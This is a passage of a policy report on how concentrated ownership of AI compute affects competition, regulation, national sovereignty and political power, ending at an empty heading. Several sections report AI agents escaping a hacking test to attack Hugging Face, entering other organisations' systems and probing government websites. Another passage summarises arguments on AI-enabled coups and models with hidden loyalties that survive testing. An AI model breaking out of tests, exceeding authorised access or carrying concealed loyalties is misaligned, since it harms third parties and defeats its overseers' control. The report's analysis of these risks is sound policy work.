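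Anthropic's accounts show how strong the effect of scale could be. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.3 billion and it spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, it kept about 66% of its revenue. The $5.9 billion was another 36% of revenue, leaving 30% for salaries and everything else.

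A rival with half the revenue and the same research programme would spend 73% of its revenue on that compute. If its other costs took the same share of revenue as Anthropic's, it would make a loss equal to 7% of its revenue before paying its researchers. It could do less research, but its models might then fall behind and attract fewer customers. Investors can support such a company for a time, as they supported OpenAI and Anthropic.

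This is a tendency, and competitors can resist it. Developers that imitate a leading model may spend much less than the company that first built it, and SpaceX and Meta can fund training with money from their other businesses. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, from a far faster pace earlier in the year, as OpenAI's models improved. Customers can change models more easily than Anthropic can change suppliers. If fewer leading developers remained, each would buy more compute, and each cloud company would have fewer possible tenants of that size.

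### What competition authorities have found

In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received combinations of equity, shares of revenue and rights to influence or restrict their partners, and that the developers had to spend much of the cloud companies' investment on those companies' services. The staff warned that such terms could limit other companies' access to compute, make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals.

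The study did not accuse any company of breaking the law and imposed no remedy. Some of the terms were already changing when it appeared. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI that month. Later contracts have loosened exclusivity but greatly increased the amounts developers must spend. In its prospectus, Anthropic repeats the FTC's concern about information and warns that its ties to cloud providers could attract further antitrust scrutiny.

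The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed an investigation of the whole cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It attributed the low rate of switching to technical barriers and egress fees, which providers charge customers for moving data out. It also found that Microsoft's software licences put AWS and Google at a disadvantage. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the authority to set binding rules for them. The group did not impose remedies itself.

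In November 2025 the European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on large digital "gatekeepers". Two concern whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers even though they do not meet the law's usual numerical thresholds. The Commission aimed to finish those in about 12 months, and a gatekeeper then has six months to comply. The third, with a target of 18 months, concerns whether the law's existing duties suit cloud computing.

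The British and European cases mainly concern ordinary business customers, and their most obvious remedies would do less for AI developers. At 5 cents per gigabyte, moving 100 million gigabytes out of a cloud would cost $5 million, which is trivial compared with Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon. Limits on exclusivity, on the length of take-or-pay contracts or on the use of a tenant's confidential information would affect developers more. But if contracts were shorter, owners might refuse to build the capacity and lenders might refuse to finance it.

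## What regulators gain and lose when few companies hold compute

Having few suppliers is an advantage for officials who supervise AI safety, although competition authorities treat it as a problem. Five US companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a government could learn a lot about where large models are trained by questioning those five. But the same companies can afford to contest rules in court or build their next campus elsewhere, and they can limit what officials find out.

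### The four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

Compute is detectable, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling equipment. It is excludable, because whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging them. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, however, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. Compute is also quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. Its supply chain is concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the advanced chips on machines that only ASML produces.

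These properties could help governments see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing capacity towards particular uses and enforce rules by withholding access to it. Sastry and colleagues think rules on the use of finished models would not be enough alone, because a copy of a model could be stolen and run on relatively few chips. They also acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. To learn that, a regulator needs information from the company that runs the data centre.

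Only some of this depends on how many companies hold the data centres.

| Property | Where it comes from | Effect of having few data-centre holders |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Size and power use of each site | Sites are no easier to see, but there are fewer companies to question |
| Excludable | Physical control of the chips | Fewer companies have to refuse a customer |
| Quantifiable | Chip counts and rated speeds | Fewer sets of records, but internal use may leave no invoices |
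| Concentrated supply chain | TSMC, ASML and the memory makers | None |

If five companies owned 100 data-centre campuses, officials who wanted to know what was running inside would have to question only those five, rather than 100 companies if each campus had a different owner. Satellite images would show the same campuses in either case.

Even if all five hyperscalers refused to serve a developer, it would not be completely cut off from compute. The remaining 29% of the world's chips amount to about 5.8 million H100e, more than three times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Most of those chips have other users, many of them in China, so the developer would struggle to rent enough quickly. Refusing service also would not stop Google, Meta and SpaceX, which train models on chips they own.

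Compute use can even become harder to measure when one company both owns the chips and uses them. OpenAI's rented capacity appears in its suppliers' contracts and bills as well as in its own records. Outsiders can only guess at Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips, because no outside supplier has records of it. A regulator could demand Google's internal records but couldn't check them against another company's accounts.

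Akimitsu found that the supply chain's tightest points are packaging and lithography, so it would be just as concentrated if a thousand companies owned data centres. Much of the leverage that Sastry and colleagues describe therefore belongs to governments with authority over chip and equipment makers. Those suppliers can also impose checks. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

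### Duties set by compute and revenue

Training compute is a convenient legal test because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also sets duties by compute or revenue. Utah's HB 286 would have used the same thresholds as California's law, but it died in the state senate after the White House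 called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Its sponsor plans to reintroduce it.

| Measure | Main test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute and revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
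| US FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Bill in Congress |
| Utah HB 286 | 10²⁶ FLOP; heavier duties from $500 million in revenue | Failed in 2026 |

These thresholds are low compared with the capacity of the largest developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their rated speed. That number of chips looks too high. At the H100's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second, 38,000 would be enough, or about 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. A tenth as many would reach the EU's threshold.

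A compute threshold therefore works whether or not a few companies dominate, and it can apply to developers far smaller than OpenAI. The revenue test again limits the heaviest duties to a handful of companies. This spares small businesses, but a new laboratory with rich investors and few customers could train a very large model and avoid those duties. Training methods that use less compute will also weaken any fixed compute threshold.

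Having few large developers helps a small agency. An agency with fifty specialists could assign ten to each of five companies, but only one to each of fifty. But when there are few developers, one badly informed decision by the agency affects a large part of the industry.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed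 agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Compute thresholds usually rely on developers to report their own training runs. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies act as a check, as banks do against money laundering. Cloud companies would protect customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers declare and cut off those who break the rules.

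When a customer asked for a very large cluster, the cloud company would first establish who the customer was and what they planned to do. It would then compare the stated plan with data it already collects for billing and maintenance. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could perform just over 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, and at 34% of that speed about 3.5 × 10²⁵. Without looking at the customer's code, the cloud company could tell that the run almost certainly stayed below a 10²⁶ threshold but may have crossed the EU's lower one. Distinguishing training from other work requires further technical checks.

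Regulators could more easily detect a training run split across clouds if there were fewer cloud companies. If a developer performed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of one run on each of three companies' clouds, no company would see a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, although the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶. A regulator would have to combine the companies' records to find that total, which is easier with three companies than with thirty.

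The US government began to set up such a system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large clusters to report their location and capacity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The proposal did not cover domestic customers. Heim and colleagues also note that no authority required a cloud company to stop a dangerous run.

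President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The customer-identification part also rested on a 2021 order, so the revocation alone did not end the proposal, but a proposed rule is not legally binding. The department addressed rented compute again on 16 November 2026, with an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. That rule is for export control, a narrower purpose than checking large training runs by any customer.

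A cloud company may also inspect its best customer poorly. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a cloud company and a developer have close financial ties. Those ties have since grown. Amazon both supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, and SpaceX reportedly gets about a third of its revenue from Anthropic. SpaceX would therefore have a strong reason to contest a regulator's order to cut Anthropic off.

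Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, protection for whistleblowers, licences for cloud companies and limits on the closest partnerships. Spot checks and whistleblower protection look most practical, because the partnerships' existing contracts run into the 2030s. Oversight through cloud companies works best when there are a few large ones that don't depend on any one customer. Anthropic's plan to lease chips directly moves away from that, since the companies running the data centres may depend on a single tenant.

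### Control over grid connections

Governments also control whether a data centre can have electricity, however many companies own chips. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to join the state grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres.

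The two pauses were stronger together than either was alone. A developer can avoid the grid queue by generating its own power, but gas turbines need air permits, and from late September to mid-November Texas held up both routes. The regulator then resumed issuing permits, and SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid pause apparently continued, as the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due by 10 December.

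ERCOT had more than 474 GW of requests in its queue by August. In September it excluded 302 GW from the group study and conditionally placed 66 GW in the top tier. Grid officials, unlike forecasters, can therefore make developers prove that their projects are serious. A proposed standard contract would also make large customers pay the full cost of their connection and allow audits of their electricity use.

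A general pause lets companies keep the sites they already run but makes newcomers wait, so a long pause could make ownership more concentrated. Texas was also examining electricity prices, water and grid reliability, and could delay a campus without finding out whether it would train a frontier model or recommend videos.

November's election may matter more than the audit. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027 and has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers write stricter rules.

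### How companies gain leverage over governments

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups are good at organising to influence policy. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $10 billion a year. A company with a quarter of the market would lose $2.5 billion, so spending $100 million to block the rule would be worthwhile even if no other company contributed. If 100 equal companies shared the market, each would lose only $100 million and would prefer the others to pay for the campaign.

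Chip exports provide the clearest recent example of access to officials, although the company involved, Nvidia, is a supplier to the data-centre owners. Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. They also cite a *New York Times* report on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer that Commerce Department agents were investigating for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Few companies could have had such close contact with an investigation, though this sequence does not prove that Nvidia influenced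 it.

Lobbying often fails. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The association estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

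Competition for investment also gives companies influence. Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a few buyers can be large enough to affect a whole electricity system and still be free to choose between jurisdictions. If one state asks for stricter safeguards and its neighbour offers a tax break, a company planning a $40 billion campus can use each state's terms to bargain with the other. The government's bargaining position improves once the campus is running, because the company can't move it cheaply. Texas, where many companies have already built, is considering phasing out some of its tax incentives, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

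Governments also need compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that the quickest way to give public researchers access is to buy credits from existing cloud companies, but this strengthens the largest of them. It could also weaken the independent check that these researchers might provide on developers' claims. Marciniak argues that universities need enough capacity of their own to test such claims without relying on the companies they are evaluating.

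The hardest problem to solve may be that regulators depend on companies for information. ERCOT's audit, for example, relied on a questionnaire, which 93% of the companies had answered by early November. A new congressional caucus on AI safety plans to assess incidents partly through its members' industry contacts.

### What the EU could find out in 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over the largest models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 3% fine is about 11 days' revenue, so losing the European market would be a much greater threat to a leading developer. A spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen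 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power depends on access to European customers, so it applies even to a model trained in Texas, but it would not stop the training.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each request was headed "Simple request for information". The Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision, so the heading suggests it started with the less forceful kind. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

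The questions became more urgent that July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hardwareluxx also cites a Euronews report that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate.

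On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

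The Commission could send its questions easily because it had few companies to supervise, but this did little to help it check their answers. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. Both steps could reduce its reliance on the companies over time.

It is also unclear whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official argues that the Act applies once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree, and the companies could challenge that interpretation in court. According to Hardwareluxx's October report, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

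### Voluntary pauses and the White House accord

The developers acted faster than any regulator. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. By 25 September OpenAI had again stopped training its latest models, after agents probed US government websites. It said it would resume once confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

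These pauses show that a developer can stop training within days without help from the owners of its chips. The owners have little reason to object, because they still receive rent under a take-or-pay contract. The developer can also use some of the idle chips to serve customers, which makes a short pause cheaper. But each company chose when to stop, what to exclude from the pause and when to restart, and the public had to rely largely on the company's own account. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite the August pause.

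The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, an arrangement the Associated Press described as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers most of the leading US developers but not Amazon and Microsoft, which own two of the largest stocks of AI chips and could enforce its terms by withholding capacity.

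Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If the others slowed down without Meta, they would risk losing customers to a well-financed competitor.

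### Coordination and antitrust

Economists have a simple model of why a small group finds it easier to keep an agreement. Suppose *n* equal companies share a profit of 1 in every period as long as all of them keep to it. A company that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit once, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. If each company values next period's profit at a fraction *δ* of this period's, keeping the agreement is worth (1/*n*) ÷ (1 − *δ*). That is at least as much as the single gain from cheating when

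*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

In the model, two companies will cooperate if they value the next period at least half as much as the current one. With five companies, each must value it at least 80% as much, and with twenty, at least 95%. Cooperation is also easier among few companies because each can watch the others more closely. Real developers differ in size, and one that expects a decisive lead may care little about later periods, so the model probably understates how hard an agreement on pacing would be to keep.

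The agreement would have to include the users of compute, since they decide what to train. An agreement among the five large US developers could cover a larger share of frontier training than of total compute, because many other chips run products such as recommendation systems. It would still leave out Chinese developers.

The same model describes a cartel, so pacing raises antitrust questions. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals that jointly delay their products are limiting what customers can buy. Good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to claiming that competition was unreasonable.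 Informal government approval is not a reliable defence either, as the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). EU law also prohibits such agreements but exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers.

Developers have safer options. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, although a public promise to stop if others do could become evidence of an agreement. They can also ask the government to impose the same duty on everyone, since US law generally protects joint lobbying. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A legal duty would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

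The content of an agreement also matters. If five developers agreed to let independent evaluators run the same tests before each release, they could still compete over who passed first. An agreement not to release new models before a certain date would remove that competition and be much harder to defend without a law requiring it.

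## Compute, states and political power

A government can enforce a national law on AI only if it has power over a data centre, the company that runs it or the suppliers that equip it, and these are often in different countries. A data centre in Frankfurt may belong to an American cloud company and contain chips that an American firm designed and a Taiwanese firm made. Germany, the United States and Taiwan then each have some power over it.

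### Territory, ownership and chips

Governments use the term "compute sovereignty" for secure access to the AI compute that their companies, public bodies and researchers need. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), measure it at three levels: the amount of compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. They surveyed nine cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market.

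Cloud regions are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of 225 regions counted, 132 had AI chips, and these were spread over 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training. The table combines ITPro's location figures with ownership figures from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

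| Cloud regions with AI chips | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| Run by companies from there | 87 | 39 | 6 | Not surveyed |

The EU has 27 regions, slightly more than the United States, but the counts imply that American or Chinese companies run at least 21 of them. American companies run at least 61 regions outside their own country. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that over 95% of AI chips come from US companies, and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. The United States is less independent than these figures suggest, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips.

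Counting regions gives a small cluster in South Africa the same weight as a huge one in Virginia, and it leaves out private campuses such as Colossus. The United States has 20% of the regions in the survey but about 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset of AI supercomputers. China has 17% of the regions and 15% of the performance.

### Overlapping jurisdictions

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim authority over a data centre. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often the nationality principle gives a foreign government a claim. It uses public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing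 and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion.

US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total value because they included the largest ones. Among projects described as serving AI, the US share of value was 56%. Projects run by Chinese companies made up 5% of total value, although the researchers think they missed many Chinese projects. Projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator. Excluding those would raise the US share to 75%. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers began with a list of well-known cloud companies and would have missed lesser-known operators more often.

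Suppose an Indian developer rents chips from an American cloud company at a site near Mumbai. India can inspect the building or close it. The US government can order the company to hand over records or cancel the account. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to provide data stored abroad. If India and the United States give conflicting orders, the company has to break one country's law. Which one it obeys will depend on the penalties and how much business it has in each country.

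### China's share in gigawatts and in H100e

China had 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100e, so a gigawatt of Chinese-owned chips did about 40% as much calculation as a gigawatt elsewhere. The gigawatt figure is useful for planning electricity supply, while the H100e figure is a better guide to how many large models Chinese companies could train.

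Both figures count chips by owner and leave out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Smuggled chips are estimated at 0.3 to 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI's world total already includes them under other owners, so adding them to China's roughly 1 million would raise its share to between 6.5% and 13%. Even 13% is about half the share Google owned.

Pilz and colleagues found that China had a 15% share in March 2025, measured by where the computing capacity is located. Their dataset includes few of Google's own chips, which makes China's share look larger. China's share has also fallen over time, according to Epoch AI.

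### The default forecast for 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts regional shares in gigawatts, assuming current policies continue. The third column multiplies these shares by the forecast world total of 373 GW. The last column shows what the shares would be in H100e if Chinese chips still did 40% as much calculation per gigawatt as other chips.

| Region | Forecast share of GW | Capacity | Share of H100e |
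|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A little under 70% | About 255 GW | 75% |
| China | About 15% | About 56 GW | 7% |
| Rest of the world | About 11% | About 41 GW | 12% |
| Europe | Just over 5% | About 21 GW | 6% |

The European figure is the best supported, because it comes from a database of existing and announced AI sites of at least 10 MW. It assumes companies will complete most of the announced sites. Europe's capacity would grow about tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2031, but its share would rise only briefly, to 8% in 2028, before returning close to today's level.

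The forecast for the rest of the world relies partly on very large announcements, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, 5 GW in India and 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia. The listed projects add up to almost 24 GW, so another 17 GW would have to come from smaller sites or unannounced projects. China's 15% comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project.

The US share is what remains after subtracting the other regions' shares. It would rise to about 77% if half of the capacity forecast for Europe and the rest of the world never opened and its chips went to American sites. It would be nearly 78% if capacity were counted by operator and US companies ran 56% of the capacity in those two regions, as they did in the sample of AI projects by value.

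### Export controls and licences

Export controls stop new chips from arriving but leave a country with those it already has. They still reduce its share of the world's compute quickly, because world capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year. A country with 5% of the world's compute that received no more chips would have 2.3% after one year and 1% after two. China can limit this decline by making its own chips. After the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Huawei became the country's largest source of AI computing capacity by rated speed.

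US policy has since combined access with restrictions. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. November's interim rule, meanwhile, covers restricted chips that Chinese developers use in data centres abroad. Without such a rule, a developer that could not import a chip might rent it in another country.

An operator can cut off cloud service within hours, since it only has to close an account. Richardson and colleagues therefore see operators as a way for governments to complement export controls by regulating chips that have already left the country. But each time a government uses operators this way, it gives foreign customers a reason to choose another supplier.

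Governments can also attach conditions to export licences, as the US has done in the Gulf. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, or their equivalent, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kW each, 35,000 processors need some 70 MW, under 2% of the capacity planned in the Emirates. G42 and Humain therefore need further approvals to fill their sites, and the US government can check their conduct before granting each one.

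The Gulf states have some leverage in return, because they offer land, energy and money that American companies want. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators, so it has an alternative if American terms become too strict. That alternative is weak for the largest projects, because Chinese suppliers would struggle to replace several gigawatts of Nvidia chips.

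### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic's older models remained available.

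Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used the Export Administration Regulations. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. The department had lifted the controls by 1 July but had still not explained them to the company, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

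Having a data centre on its own soil would not have protected a foreign country from this order, because the restriction applied to the model and its users wherever the chips were. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. That is plausible, since Europe could threaten American companies' sites in return. Local chips would also let European companies run other models, but the companies could replace Fable 5 only if a comparable model were available.

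### What governments can buy

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter standards of European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. It aims to exclude non-EU cloud providers from sensitive work. The Act addresses location and ownership but not the EU's dependence on American chips.

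American companies also sell "sovereign" products, such as cloud services that keep data within a country. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), examines those sold by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products can give a country more control over infrastructure and data, but they also deepen its reliance on the same companies, according to CIO Dive's report on the study. For example, a government that builds its system around Nvidia's products would find it costly to switch to AMD's.

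Owning much more compute would be expensive. Europe 2031 describes an alternative scenario in which Europe reaches 15% of world compute by 2031, about 35 GW more than in the default forecast. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the extra capacity would cost about $1.4 trillion. Chip factories are already producing close to their limit, so most of Europe's gain would come from the US share, which would fall by about nine percentage points. Brookings (2026), a US think tank, instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments identify what they depend on at each level, spread it over several suppliers, and require systems that they can move between providers. For most countries this is the only affordable choice, although it offers little protection at levels where nearly all the suppliers are American.

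### From compute to political power

A company or a group of officials might also use concentrated compute to gain power within a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the most detailed version of this argument. It has five premises:

1. AI systems will surpass the best human experts at work that helps someone seize power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems.
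2. Anyone with enough compute will be able to run these systems in enormous numbers.
3. A few people will have exclusive access to the most capable systems.
4. They will be able to use that access to take control of armed forces or government institutions.
5. They will then be able to stay in power without broad support, because AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers need today.

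Davidson and colleagues also describe two risks that depend less on who has the most chips. Leaders could bring AI that obeys only them into the army or civil service, or developers could build systems with a hidden loyalty that survives testing. All of this requires far more capable AI than existed when they wrote in April 2025. AI has since advanced most visibly in hacking. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had found severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* in The Indian Express.

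The second premise rests on a calculation. Davidson and colleagues expect the largest AI company to have about 100 million H100e by 2030. At 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, these would perform about 10²³ FLOP per second. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of it.

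By the same method, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run between 14,000 and 140 million copies. That range is too wide to show when an AI workforce would be large enough to matter. Relative shares are still important, because a company with twice as many chips as its rival could run twice as many copies, whatever the true figure for the brain.

### Does more compute bring a lead?

The third premise requires one developer to be well ahead of the others. Compute used for training has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, as Pilz and colleagues report. If two developers' compute grows at the same rate, the larger one reaches any given size of training run earlier by

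lead in years = ln(ratio of their compute) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

A developer with twice as much compute as a rival is about six months ahead at that growth rate. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025, a lead of just over three months. A two-year lead would require about 17 times as much compute as the nearest rival, and none of the forecasts for 2027 or 2028 implies such a gap.

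Better methods can easily outweigh a lead of a few months. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, yet six months later the US government considered its models the ones to restrict. This suggests that a developer can be at the frontier with moderately fewer chips than its rivals.

Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to widen once AI can do AI research better than people. If research at the leading developer then went ten times faster, a developer with a three-month lead would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace before its rival reached the same point. But AIs doing research also need chips for their experiments, so ten times as many of them would probably speed up research by much less than ten times. A small difference in compute could still become decisive if the feedback from better AI to faster research were strong, which makes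 this the most uncertain step in the argument.

### Does a lead bring control?

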